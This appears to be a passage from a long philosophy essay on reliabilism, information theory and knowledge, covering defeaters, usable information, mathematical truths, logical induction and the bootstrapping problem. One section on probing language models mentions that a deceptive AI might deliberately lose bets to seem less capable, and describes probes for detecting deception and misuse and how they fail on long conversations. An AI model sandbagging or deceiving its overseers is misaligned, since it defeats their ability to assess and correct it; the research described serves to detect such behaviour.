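The condition gives the wrong result if someone then discredits the defeater. Suppose the curator, Cora, tells Dina that Steph is thinking of a different sculpture. Dina's original belief seems justified again, but she could still have used the generally reliable process of believing Steph. The condition also implies that there are defeaters where there are none. Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a sceptic in 1975, would have advised people to believe,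 and he would follow that advice if he thought of it. Unger would have told him to suspend judgment about the tree. So Harry has a reliable process available that would make him give up his belief, but this hardly makes the belief unjustified. We could count only processes the person *ought* to use, but that would explain justification in terms of what people ought to believe, which Goldman wanted to avoid.

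*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) tries to solve the problem by changing which beliefs we compare. In its main example, Una and Bianca are on Mars with a reliable thermometer. Each takes a measurement and believes it. Bianca then takes a second measurement and gets a different result, but she keeps her original belief. Only Bianca's belief seems unjustified, although both women would be wrong in the same situations, whenever their first measurement was wrong.

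Suppose they want to know only whether the temperature is above a certain level, that both answers are equally likely, and that each measurement independently has a 95% chance of being right. Over all occasions, the belief Bianca forms from her first measurement carries 0.714 bits of information, and taking a second measurement and ignoring it doesn't reduce that amount. But on the 9.5% of occasions when the two measurements disagree, the first is right exactly half the time, so over those occasions alone her belief carries no information.

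*Reliabilism and Defeat* in effect proposes using these occasions. When we ask whether beliefs like Bianca's tend to be true, we should judge similarity by her whole state of mind, including the evidence she ignores. Tang's rule about fuller evidence works similarly for credences and would require Bianca's to fall to 50%.

The proposal also covers evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty. A pilot works out from the dials that there is enough fuel, and then hears that the plane is at a height where lack of oxygen can impair thinking without the person noticing. The calculation was correct, so anyone who made the same inference from the same dials would be right. On the paper's account, similar beliefs need not have the same content, so we should also count the different, false conclusions that other pilots reach when they make mistakes at that height.

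But if ignored evidence can take justification away, it seems that ignored evidence can also provide justification. Suppose Bianca simply guesses whether the temperature is above the level, then takes a measurement that agrees with her guess and ignores it. Across the occasions when this happens, 95% of her guesses are true and they carry 0.714 bits of information about the temperature, though nothing connects them to it. Selecting the occasions when the guess and the measurement agree is enough to create the correlation. Her belief is still only a guess, and she deserves no credit for evidence she ignored. The paper calls this problem "uplift" and concludes that reliabilists need two notions of similarity, and so two notions of reliability. For example, one could require a belief to be reliable both given its causes alone and given everything in the believer's mind. The guess would fail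 the first requirement, and Bianca's original belief would fail the second because of the conflicting measurement.

### Combining reliability with evidence

Others have added an evidence requirement to reliabilism. In 2010 Comesaña proposed that a justified belief must come from a reliable process and rest on evidence that the person has. Norman has no evidence about where the president is, so on this view his belief is unjustified.

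Beddor asks why a clairvoyant hunch can't itself be evidence, especially if it comes with a distinctive feeling. We could reply that evidence must support the belief, but Norman's hunch easily meets this requirement if support means making the belief objectively probable. The same difficulty arises when a patient has symptoms that only one disease can cause, but a trainee doctor who hasn't studied doesn't know this. The symptoms make the disease practically certain, yet they don't seem to justify the trainee in believing that the patient has it. Comesaña later stopped explaining support by objective probability, and Beddor thinks this abandons the attempt to explain justification in terms that don't already presuppose it.

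Beddor himself suggests explaining evidence in terms of reliability. On this theory, a person has a reason to believe something if some reliable process available to them would lead from their current state to that belief. For example, seeing a sunset is a reason to believe that the sun is setting. A defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false, or that the original reason is not a good sign that the belief is true.

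To work out which reasons survive, Beddor borrows a procedure from the philosopher John Pollock. All reasons count as "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is "out" if a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it, and in otherwise. For Dina, after she has heard from both Steph and Cora, the result is:

| Level | The sculpture looks red | Steph: the lights are red | Cora: Steph is mistaken |
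|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In | In | In |
| 1 | Out | Out | In |
| 2 and above | In | Out | In |

Dina's original reason ends up permanently in, so her belief is justified again. Without Cora, Steph's reason would stay in, and Dina's would stay out from level 1 on. Harry also keeps his justification. Predicting Unger's advice would lead him to a belief about Unger, but that belief gives him no reason to think the tree isn't there or his eyes are misleading him. Norman's hunch is a reason to believe that the president is in New York, but his long experience without any sign of clairvoyance defeats it.

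This theory handles defeat better than Goldman's condition does, and it explains reasons entirely in terms of reliability. But it doesn't imply that Renée's belief is justified. Seeming to see a cup is a reason to believe there is one only if perception is reliable, and in her world it isn't. Beddor would still have to measure reliability in some other world to call her belief justified.

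## The computer and its case: information nobody can use

Unlike Truetemp, who has beliefs about the temperature, a computer's metal case has no beliefs about anything, yet it may carry as much information about its surroundings as the computer inside it. Alex Flint uses this example in *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts about what it would mean, in terms of physics alone, for knowledge to build up in some part of the world. Flint works on AI safety and wanted a way to tell what an AI system knows by examining its insides. The introduction to the series, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), therefore rules out any definition that takes "agent" or "computer" as a basic term. Resemblance between a region and its surroundings won't work as a definition either, because a map of a coastline stored in computer memory looks nothing like the coastline.

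### Light on a metal box

Flint imagines a shipping container that holds a computer with a camera. The computer searches for an object and records its position. If we set up the container many times with the object in different places, we could measure the mutual information between the computer and its surroundings. We wouldn't need to know how the memory represents positions, or even that it belongs to a computer. If there are 16 equally likely positions, a computer that always finds the object ends up with 4 bits of mutual information with the object's position.

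But light from the object falls on the computer's case as well as the camera. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and over time these changes come to depend on where the object is. Measured atom by atom, the case could carry the same 4 bits.

A second example is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer is surely learning about itself. Yet the mutual information between anything and itself is just its entropy, I(X;X) = H(X), so by this measure the computer had complete information about itself all along, as does a rock. We can easily answer this example by measuring the information between the computer's memory and its circuits instead. That information rises from zero as the computer draws the diagram, as long as we consider an ensemble of computers with different circuits. The example of the computer's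 case is harder to dismiss.

Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because it must also be useful and accessible. One could object that the computer's case can't refute a claim about beliefs, because a processor of evidence has to end in a state that serves as a belief, and the case never does. Dretske could say the same, since on his theory information yields knowledge only by causing a belief. But this objection doesn't help someone who has only a physical description and wants to find out which states, if any, are beliefs.

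### Can we get the information out of the case?

Several readers defended mutual information by arguing that the case has little of it. One expected the case's information about the object to disappear with less precise measurements. If we can't distinguish arrangements of single atoms, the case looks the same wherever the object is, while the computer's memory still gives a clear answer. Another reader argued that moving a few atoms of a rock on the moon would change its traces of human history, but a ship's map of the coast would stay the same if a few of the ship's atoms were out of place.

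Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, argued that the information disappears if we allow for our uncertainty about everything else that affects the case. He compared the situation to a one-time pad, a perfectly secure cipher. To encrypt a message of 0s and 1s, the sender takes a random key of the same length and flips each digit of the message where the key has a 1. Someone who sees only the result learns nothing about the message, because every possible message is as likely as it was before. Similarly, if we don't know what state the case's atoms were in before, we can't tell which of their present features come from the object. Varma accepted that photographic film is different, because we know what unexposed film is like.

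This reply works only if the background noise hides the signal completely. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each mark on the case agrees with its position 51% of the time, independently of the other marks. A single mark carries only about 0.0003 bits, but if we could read 10,000 marks and go by the majority, we would be right about 98% of the time. Something as large as a computer case collects far more marks than that under steady light, so noise alone may well not erase the information.

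A commenter on *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, duck_master, took the opposite view and accepted that the rock has knowledge. On this view, a rock described atom by atom knows a great deal about human affairs, while the same rock described as ordinary stone knows roughly what it is made of and how it broke. This is consistent, but it makes what something knows depend on how finely we describe it. Flint answered that the question was whether a system could act on the information.

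Coarser measurement also excludes only fragile information. A hard disk full of encrypted files has large, stable states that we can copy without error, but they are as useless to most people as the marks on the case.

### Two more attempts at a definition

Flint next tried to say which physical states count. A *digital abstraction layer* is a way of grouping a system's detailed states so that knowing its present group is enough to predict its next one. For example, many arrangements of electrons in a memory cell count as "high", and many others as "low". If we know whether each cell is high or low, we can predict what the computer will do next without knowing where any electron is. Most groupings don't have this property. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. If we know only whether the number of cells switched on in each row is odd or even,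 we can't predict whether that number will be odd or even at the next step.

The proposal was that knowledge is mutual information between the groups in such a layer and the detailed state of the whole system. This covers computer memory and the genome, whose four bases give up to 2 bits each, but leaves out the marks on the case. However, it overstates the knowledge of a machine that merely records. A robot vacuum cleaner that stores every image from its camera has at least as much information as one that uses the same images to build a model of its surroundings and then deletes them. Building the model cannot add information, by the data processing inequality, and will usually lose some. Yet Flint would worry more about a vacuum cleaner that had worked out a model of human psychology than about one with a disk full of video.

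*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* examines the next proposal, which defines knowledge by its effect on behaviour. A computer-driven go-kart sees a right-hand bend ahead. Just as it begins to turn, we freeze the world and replace the bend with a left-hand one. The go-kart takes this bend worse than if the bend had been left-hand from the start, because it has already committed to turning right. The proposal measures how much the go-kart knew by the size of this loss. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall loses nothing from the swap, so it knew nothing about the bend. If we fit it with a hard disk that records everything its sensors detect, it still loses nothing, so by this test it still knows nothing about the bend, which is the right result.

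The test fails for a ship that sinks after its crew make an accurate map of a coast but before anyone uses it. Nobody's behaviour depended on the map, but it seems wrong to say that no knowledge was building up on board. A reader replied that the ship and the recorder should be treated the same way. If the map counts because someone could have boarded the ship and read it, the recordings count because someone could have removed the disk. The same reader noted that the two differ because a map is ready to use, while it takes a lot of computation to work out the shape of a track from raw sensor readings.

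Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, proposed keeping the simplest definition, on which knowledge is just mutual information, and building the more demanding kinds of knowledge on top of it. Information is accessible, relative to some goal, if it helps whatever holds it achieve that goal. If an event in the night slightly rearranges some cells in a sleeping person's body, the body has information about the event, but that information doesn't help the person do anything. Flint liked the approach but pointed out that it requires a definition of a goal, which is hard to give in physical terms. The approach also runs into the problem of the sunken map, unless it counts what information *could* help with as well as what it does help with.

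### What an encrypted file contains

These examples all arise because mutual information measures what an ideal reader could find out, and Shannon's formula doesn't limit how much computing that reader may do.

Encryption shows how large the difference can be. Let M be a message, K the key and C the encrypted file. Anyone with both the file and the key can recover the message, so the only thing that keeps the message uncertain, once one has the file, is uncertainty about the key:

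H(M|C) ≤ H(K)

Modern ciphers often use a key of 128 bits. If the message has an entropy of a million bits, the encrypted file therefore carries at least 999,872 bits of information about it, even for someone who doesn't have the key. An ideal reader could try every key and see which ones turn the file into something sensible. A real machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to get through them all. (The one-time pad escapes this argument because its key is as long as the message.)

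Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. Each rule f takes a signal x and gives a probability f[x](t) to every possible state t of the target. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any of these rules can achieve:

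H_V(T|X) = lowest average, over all f in V, of −log₂ f[x](t)

H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictions made without the signal. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|X)

Xu and colleagues require that V always allow the reader to ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if the signal and the target are independent, and it equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible rule.

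For example, in a very small cipher, the message is a single digit, 0 or 1, with equal probability. The key is another random digit, and the encrypted digit is the message, flipped if the key is 1. Suppose a reader can base a prediction on only one digit at a time.

| What the reader has | Mutual information with the message, in bits | Usable information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The encrypted digit alone | 0 | 0 |
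| The encrypted digit and the key | 1 | 0 |
| The decrypted digit and the key | 1 | 1 |

In the first row there is no information to use, which is how Varma saw the computer's case. In the second row, the two digits together contain all the information, but neither contains any alone. Decrypting the message for the reader raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit without changing the mutual information.

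Xu and colleagues say that this violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, says that it doesn't, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. They agree about the facts. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and it need not hold for usable information.

Usable information can also differ between the two directions, although mutual information is always the same in both. For example, a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, is easy to compute from the file but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. duck_master used this to distinguish knowledge from knowledge that one can act on, by imagining a computer that stores only the hashes of everything it observes.

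### How far usable information helps

The new measure gives sensible results for most of Flint's examples. For anyone without an atomic-scale scanner and an enormous computer, the case has practically no usable information about the object, while the memory has all 4 bits. Turning a recording into a model loses mutual information but can increase the information a driver can use in the half-second before a bend. The sunken map has plenty of usable information for anyone who can read maps, even if nobody ever reads it.

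The measure has to count computing time. Chloe Thompson, another commenter on Flint's introduction, suggested using the length of the shortest program that could recover the facts from the record. She soon withdrew the idea because a short program can take a very long time to run. A program that tries every possible key is short, so by her measure an encrypted file would be almost as accessible as a plain one.

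Usable information has drawbacks too. We now have to choose a set of prediction rules as well as an ensemble. If we choose rules that suit a physicist of the distant future, the case may turn out to hold a lot of usable information. Usable information also depends on the *best* rule in the set, which may not be the one the reader follows, so the observer who always mistakes tied laces for untied ones still gets credit for a full bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single instances, which can be negative when a predictor would have done better to ignore the signal.

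Usable information also concerns one target at a time. In Flint's example, someone records the moon's path by cutting marks in wood. The marks are easier to read than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, but the textbook helps with far more questions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't specify a target. It is based on the model that gives an observer with limited computing power the shortest description of the data. The model's length measures the structure the observer can learn, called *epiplexity*, and whatever the model leaves unpredicted counts as randomness. Randomly shuffled pixels have almost no epiplexity, however many bits they take up. A disk of recordings could have a lot, and a learner who extracted it would have gained something that mutual information doesn't measure. Finzi and colleagues add that epiplexity doesn't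 indicate whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning method can be described briefly, so by Shannon's measure it learned next to nothing. They say the same of mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information.

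### Truths that could not have been otherwise

An encrypted file contains information that its readers can't use. Mathematics poses the opposite problem, because people learn things even though there is no information to gain. "2 + 2 = 4" could not have been false, so its probability is 1 and its entropy is 0. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the target, so no belief can carry any information about whether 2 + 2 = 4, however the believer arrived at it.

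Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* discusses what this means for a theory of knowledge. If knowing a fact requires receiving as many bits as the fact generates, then knowing a necessary truth requires none, and any source will do. When Bubba, the village idiot, assures us that 3 is the cube root of 27, he gives us all the information we need. Dretske's definition of the information a signal carries leads to the opposite problem. By that definition, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of its being so was less than 1 beforehand. A theorem's probability is always 1, so no signal can carry the information that it is true, and by this standard nobody can have mathematical knowledge.

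Dretske mentions three possible solutions. We could treat probabilities as degrees of confidence, so that whether we learn anything from Bubba depends on how far we trust him. We could judge Bubba by everything he might say on all sorts of topics, not only by his remark about 27. Or we could restrict the theory to facts that might have been otherwise, as Dretske did in 1981. Goldman restricted the causal theory in the same way. Restricting the theories like this is honest, but it leaves out a large part of what people know.

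Judging a source by its answers to a range of questions seems the most promising, but "all sorts of topics" is too wide a range, since a great mathematician may be very bad at remembering names and dates. Suppose instead that we pick a whole number from 1 to 100 at random and ask whether it is prime. Since 25 of these numbers are prime, the answer has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Someone who always answers correctly provides all 0.811 bits, while someone who always says "not prime" provides no information, despite being right 75% of the time.

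This ensemble makes the mutual information positive even though each answer is a necessary truth, because we are uncertain about which question will come up. Once we know that the number is 91, say, the uncertainty is gone. It is not prime, since 7 × 13 = 91, though plenty of people would have to stop and work that out. The number contains the answer in the way that an encrypted file contains its message, and arithmetic is a method of decryption. Usable information can describe the difference between readers:

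| What the reader can do with the number | Usable information about whether it is prime, in bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Check whether it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 0.29 |
| Check whether it is 1, and test for division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.81 |

This explains what a person gains from learning arithmetic better than mutual information does. But we had to choose the range of questions. If we considered only the question about 91, someone who always answered "not prime" would be perfectly reliable, like the person who believed a theorem because of a horoscope.

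Philosophers know a related difficulty as Benacerraf's problem. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf argued that two natural ideas about mathematics conflict. "There are three primes between 10 and 18" seems to be about numbers just as "there are three cities between Boston and Baltimore" is about cities. But numbers have no location and affect nothing. If knowing about something requires a causal connection with it, nobody can know anything about numbers. One could reply that this is a reason to drop the causal theory, which few philosophers now accept without restrictions.

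In the 1980s Hartry Field restated the problem without relying on a causal theory of knowledge. Over a wide range of mathematical claims, mathematicians mostly accept the true ones and reject the false ones, and it would be strange if nothing explained this correlation. For the primes, part of the explanation is that the steps of a division follow from what "prime" means. That explains why people who accept the axioms of arithmetic reach the right answers, but not why those axioms are true of numbers, if numbers are objects that never influence anyone.

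Theories of linguistic content have the same trouble. In the 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. A logical truth rules out nothing, so it contains no information, while a contradiction rules out everything and contains the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* notes that many people have found these results counterintuitive. By this measure, a valid proof would also never tell anybody anything new, because its conclusion rules out nothing that the premises left open.

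### Probabilities for people who haven't finished thinking

The thermodynamic argument also doesn't cover mathematics. *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* calls logical truths a complication and sets them aside. Yudkowsky explains that knowledge of them can't be used to extract work, because a reversible computer can compute them using arbitrarily little energy. Knowing a million digits of π doesn't help a demon cool water. He adds that all his conclusions are "true of the logically omniscient", who know everything that follows from what they know, and that lesser minds will be less efficient.

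So accurate beliefs about mathematics do not require observation. A person in a sealed room with a pencil can go from having no idea whether a large number is prime to being certain and correct. That takes time and effort, which a measure designed for ideal reasoners does not count.

Ordinary probability theory makes the same idealisation by requiring a credence of 1 in every logical truth, whether or not anyone has proved it. The commenter duck_master gave the everyday counterexample of not knowing what 384,384 × 20,201 was until a calculator showed it to be 7,764,941,184. In 2021 duck_master also held credences about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and then unproved conjecture about prime numbers, that look sensible but break the rules of probability. The commenter was willing to bet on it at 70% for true, 20% for false and 10% for undecidable from the standard axioms.

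In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a theory of such credences, called *logical induction*. They imagine a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if someone proves the statement, and they treat the share's price as a credence. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that sets such prices, and proved that its credences approach those of an ideal reasoner in the limit. In the meantime, the credences reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. If no such trader can predict the distant digits of π better than chance, the credence that a particular distant digit is a 7 will be close to 10%.

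With these credences, the uncertainty about such a digit is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and computing the digit removes all of it. A reasoner can therefore gain information about necessary truths, though that information is relative to the reasoner's own uncertainty, as in Yudkowsky's definition of evidence. The market at least provides an outside test of these credences, since any that miss a detectable pattern eventually lose money. But this may take a very long time, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on any interesting problem.

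### Finding out what a language model knows

Flint's practical question was how to tell what an AI system knows when its answers may be deceptive. duck_master suggested looking at which bets the system would accept. Flint replied that a deceptive system might lose money to appear less capable than it is, so the test has to examine the system's internals.

Researchers who study language models test for this by probing. They record the numbers that pass between a model's layers (its activations) as it reads a sentence. They then train a small separate program, the probe, to predict some fact from the activations, such as which words are verbs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the fact, but this does not by itself show that the model uses that information.

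In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that this inference fails if "knows" means "has information about". The activations are computed from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. A powerful enough probe can learn grammar by itself and succeed with either the activations or a list of the words, which puts the model in the same position as the computer's case.

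The usual remedy is to limit the probe, often to a weighted sum of the activations, which amounts to measuring usable information. According to *Data Checklist*, researchers proposed a conditional version of this measure in 2021 that excludes what other features already supply. It can measure what the activations make usable beyond what the same probe could get from the words. But the result depends on which probes we allow, and no theory specifies which of them matches what the model can use.

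Researchers have since put simple probes to practical use. In 2025 a team at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception by a large open model. The probes caught at least 95% of the deceptive responses in the tests when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, but the team did not consider them a robust defence. In January 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes for detecting misuse often failed when conversations were much longer than those in the training examples. A probe's reliability, like Henry's at identifying barns, therefore depends on which situations one counts. The DeepMind researchers designed versions that coped better with long conversations, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini.

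Even a probe that works everywhere shows only that something outside the model can easily extract the information. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers alter the activations the probe reads and check whether the model's answers change, much as Flint swapped the bend in front of the go-kart.

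## The fuel gauge that checks itself: the problem of circularity

Researchers can test a probe because they know from another source what it ought to detect. Roxanne, a driver whom the philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented in 2000, tests her fuel gauge without any such source. She believes whatever the gauge shows, though she has no idea whether it works. On Monday it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On Tuesday it reads "half", so she believes the tank is half full and notes that the gauge was right again. After ten days she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

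The gauge is in fact reliable, as are deduction, induction and Roxanne's eyesight. Every step seems to meet the reliabilist's standard, so her conclusion should be justified, and perhaps count as knowledge. Vogel thought this absurd and blamed reliabilism. Philosophers call her procedure *bootstrapping*.

### What the readings tell her

Suppose the tank is equally likely to be at any of five levels each day, a working gauge always shows the right level, and a broken gauge shows one of the five at random. Suppose also that Roxanne's gauge has a 0.7 probability of working. Any series of readings is equally likely from a working gauge and a broken one, so by Bayes's rule the probability stays at 0.7 however many readings she takes. Her notes don't help either, because she copies her belief about the tank from the gauge. The two match every day whether or not the gauge works, so a match carries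 no information about the gauge.

Roxanne's confidence comes from rounding up. When the gauge reads "full", the probability that the tank is full is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, because even a broken gauge is right one time in five. She treats the full tank as certain, then uses it as if she had measured the fuel separately. The probability that her perfect record is genuine, meaning that the gauge was right on all ten days, is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2¹⁰. This is almost exactly 0.7, the probability that the gauge worked in the first place.

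If she used an accurate dipstick as well, the result would be different.

| Evidence | Probability that the gauge works |
|---|---|
| Any number of readings alone | 0.70 |
| One reading that agrees with the dipstick | 0.92 |
| Two readings that agree with the dipstick | 0.98 |
| One reading that disagrees with the dipstick | 0 |

One comparison with the dipstick removes, on average, 0.58 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the gauge. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, complains that philosophers who recommend such "independent" checks rarely explain what independence requires. Here, the dipstick has to provide information about the tank that the gauge doesn't. If Roxanne had marked the dipstick's scale by copying the gauge's readings when she dipped it, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the gauge is accurate.

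The problem arises even without induction. In Titelbaum's variant, Roxanne already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, so after one look she can deduce that it is always right. Titelbaum objects that the procedure is a *no-lose investigation*. Roxanne starts with no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She can know in advance that nothing she does in the investigation will count against its reliability, and that if it is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so (assuming that bootstrapping works).

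Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The jester talks all evening, and every word happens to be true. But the king would have heard much the same if the jester had made it all up, so he has learned nothing about whether the jester is a ladies' man.

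Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule against arguments of this kind. It forbids Roxanne from using her intermediate conclusions about the tank to make the gauge's reliability more probable than the readings alone do. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, derives the rule from the ordinary requirement to update on one's total evidence. After ten days, Roxanne's credence that the gauge works should equal her initial credence that it works, conditional on those ten readings. Her beliefs about the tank add nothing, because she got them from the readings. By contrast, *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that banning such reasoning completely goes too far, and that modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism.

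Reliabilists can also reply that reliable steps may add up to an unreliable procedure. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, says that the objection relies on too crude a notion of "reliable". One way to refine it is to judge Roxanne's procedure as a whole. If all drivers tested their gauges as she does, they would pass every gauge, including the broken ones. If 70% of gauges work, the procedure would be right 70% of the time but carry no information about which ones work, like the factory inspector who approves every widget. This reply works only if the whole procedure is the process type whose reliability matters, which brings back the generality problem.

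### Testing perception by perception

Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but we have no independent way to check the senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that perception is reliable. The obvious way is to check its record, but that requires perception. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I have to look to see whether you are right. A camera would only postpone the problem, because someone has to look at the photographs. Even an ecological theory that could predict where goldfinches will be would rest on earlier observations.

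People also point out that trusting the senses lets us predict and control events, and that different observers usually agree. Alston accepts these as signs of reliability, but we learn whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether other people agree by listening to them. He calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. He thinks memory, introspection and reasoning are probably basic too.

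Anyone who argues from perception's record that perception is reliable has to assume that conclusion in practice, even though it is not one of the premises. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*, and he held that it does not prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. If reliabilism is true and perception is reliable, the premises are justified, and so is the conclusion drawn from them by induction.

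The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports that he later called this result "a stone instead of bread", because a crystal-gazer can also use the record of crystal-gazing to show that it is reliable, if it is. The result therefore doesn't tell us which sources to trust. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid had compared such attempts to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. Richard Fumerton condemned the "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity" and took it as a reason to reject externalism altogether.

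Roxanne's procedure seems worthless even though she isn't trying to persuade anyone and only lacks knowledge of whether her gauge works. This counts against the view that circular arguments fail only as a means of persuasion. On that view, a circular argument for trusting perception can't convince someone who doubts perception, because they will also doubt its premises, but it may still give its author a justified belief.

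Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses his example of a father buying a red table for his son. The son worries that the table might be white but lit by red lights. The father could reason that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white and lit by red lights. This reasoning is far too easy, but it is hard to see what is wrong with it if the table's appearance is enough for him to know its colour. Any theory faces this difficulty if it lets a source provide knowledge before we know that the source is reliable.

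The alternative is to require that we know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it. But we can apparently find out that it is reliable only by learning that some of its results are true, which also requires a source. Since we have only a few sources, we soon run out. This is the ancient *problem of the criterion*, and it leads to scepticism. James Van Cleve argued that coherentists, who think that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, face the same choice. On their view, Roxanne could go through the same steps, and her premises and conclusion would become justified at the same time.

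Most philosophers would rather accept some easy knowledge than none. The senses also differ from Roxanne's gauge because they can fail their own test. A stick in water, for example, looks bent but feels straight. If our experiences were random, predictions would regularly fail and observers would regularly disagree. That doesn't happen, which is evidence against random experiences, at least for someone who trusts memory and reasoning. But it is no evidence against a demon who deceives everyone consistently, because such a demon would produce the same agreement. With respect to the demon, we are in Roxanne's position, and the probability we first gave it will not change.

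### Defining a processor and certifying one

An account of what makes a processor of evidence correct can be circular in two ways. We might define a correct processor as one that yields knowledge, and then define knowledge as what a correct processor yields. Or we might have a good definition, but be unable to show that a particular processor meets it without using that processor.

Reliabilists avoid the circular definition, as Goldman intended, but they still can't check that perception is reliable without using perception. Whether that matters depends on what we want from the theory. A definition of a healthy heart isn't circular just because the doctors who apply it need healthy hearts themselves. But the reliabilist definition won't help someone choose between perception and a crystal ball.

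Defining a correct processor by the knowledge it yields is not always a mistake. Williamson's account of evidence also starts from knowledge. But anyone who does this gives up on explaining knowledge in terms of information.

We could instead require that most of the processor's beliefs be true. This avoids the circle, but we need an ensemble of situations in which to count the beliefs, and a probability for each situation. Those probabilities can be objective, meaning frequencies or tendencies in the world, or subjective, meaning someone's degrees of belief. Roxanne's 0.7 might be the share of working gauges in cars like hers, or it might only be how confident she feels.

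If the probabilities are objective, a processor can be correct or incorrect whatever anyone thinks of it, but we have to estimate the probabilities from observations, which itself requires processors of evidence. If they are subjective, anyone can work them out, but the test becomes too easy to pass. Beddor describes a theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, which shows that under certain conditions, people who update by Bayes's rule will expect, based on their own prior, that doing so will give them the most accurate credences available. Beddor's example is Ira, who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green with every green emerald he sees, but still expects to do very well.

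### Zellner's result

Perhaps a correct processor is simply one that follows Bayes's rule. In 1988 the econometrician Arnold Zellner gave this idea an exact form. He treated a rule for learning as a device with inputs and outputs. The inputs are a prior p(t) and a likelihood p(e|t), which is the probability that each possibility t gives to the evidence e. The outputs are a new set of credences q(t) and the overall probability of the evidence, p(e). Measuring the information in each by its logarithm, averaged over the new credences, he subtracted the input from the output:

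Σ q(t) [log₂ q(t) + log₂ p(e)] − Σ q(t) [log₂ p(t) + log₂ p(e|t)]

By Bayes's rule, p(t) p(e|t) / p(e) is p(t|e), so the difference simplifies to

Σ q(t) log₂ [ q(t) / p(t|e) ]

This is never negative, and it is zero only when q(t) equals p(t|e) for every t. Bayes's rule is therefore the only rule whose output contains exactly as much information as its input.

For example, in the test for the disease that affects one person in 1,000, Bayes's rule gives someone with a positive result a 1.9% chance of being ill. A reader who becomes 99% sure has an excess of about 5.5 bits, which neither the prior nor the test supplied. A reader who ignores the result and stays at 0.1% has an excess of 0.02 bits. This second figure is a little odd, because we would normally say this reader had lost information. Zellner's measure counts any departure from Bayes's rule as an excess, so it is better at identifying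 the right answer than at describing how other answers are wrong.

The result depends entirely on the inputs. Suppose a reader wrongly thinks one person in ten has the disease. After a positive test, Bayes's rule takes the reader to 69%, and Zellner's difference is zero. But only 1.9% of the people who test positive are ill, so the reader has a calibration error of 1.5 bits for each of them. A processor can meet Zellner's standard perfectly and still be wrong most of the time, because his difference compares credences only with the reader's own starting point. Calibration error has a similar formula but compares credences with frequencies in the world.

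### Which prior?

A three-digit sequence shows how much depends on the prior. Each digit is 0 or 1, and the first two are 1s. What is the probability that the third is also a 1?

If all eight sequences are equally likely, the answer is 1/2, because 111 and 110 have the same probability. The first two digits carry no information about the third. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed instead that each digit has the same fixed but unknown chance of being a 1, and that every value of this chance is equally likely, which makes the answer 3/4. If someone draws the digits without replacement from a barrel with three 1s and three 0s, the answer is 1/4, because only one of the four remaining digits is a 1.

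| | All sequences equally likely | Laplace's prior | Barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| Probability of 110 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 3/20 |
| Probability of a third 1 after two 1s | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Information the first two digits carry about the third, in bits | 0 | 0.126 | 0.075 |

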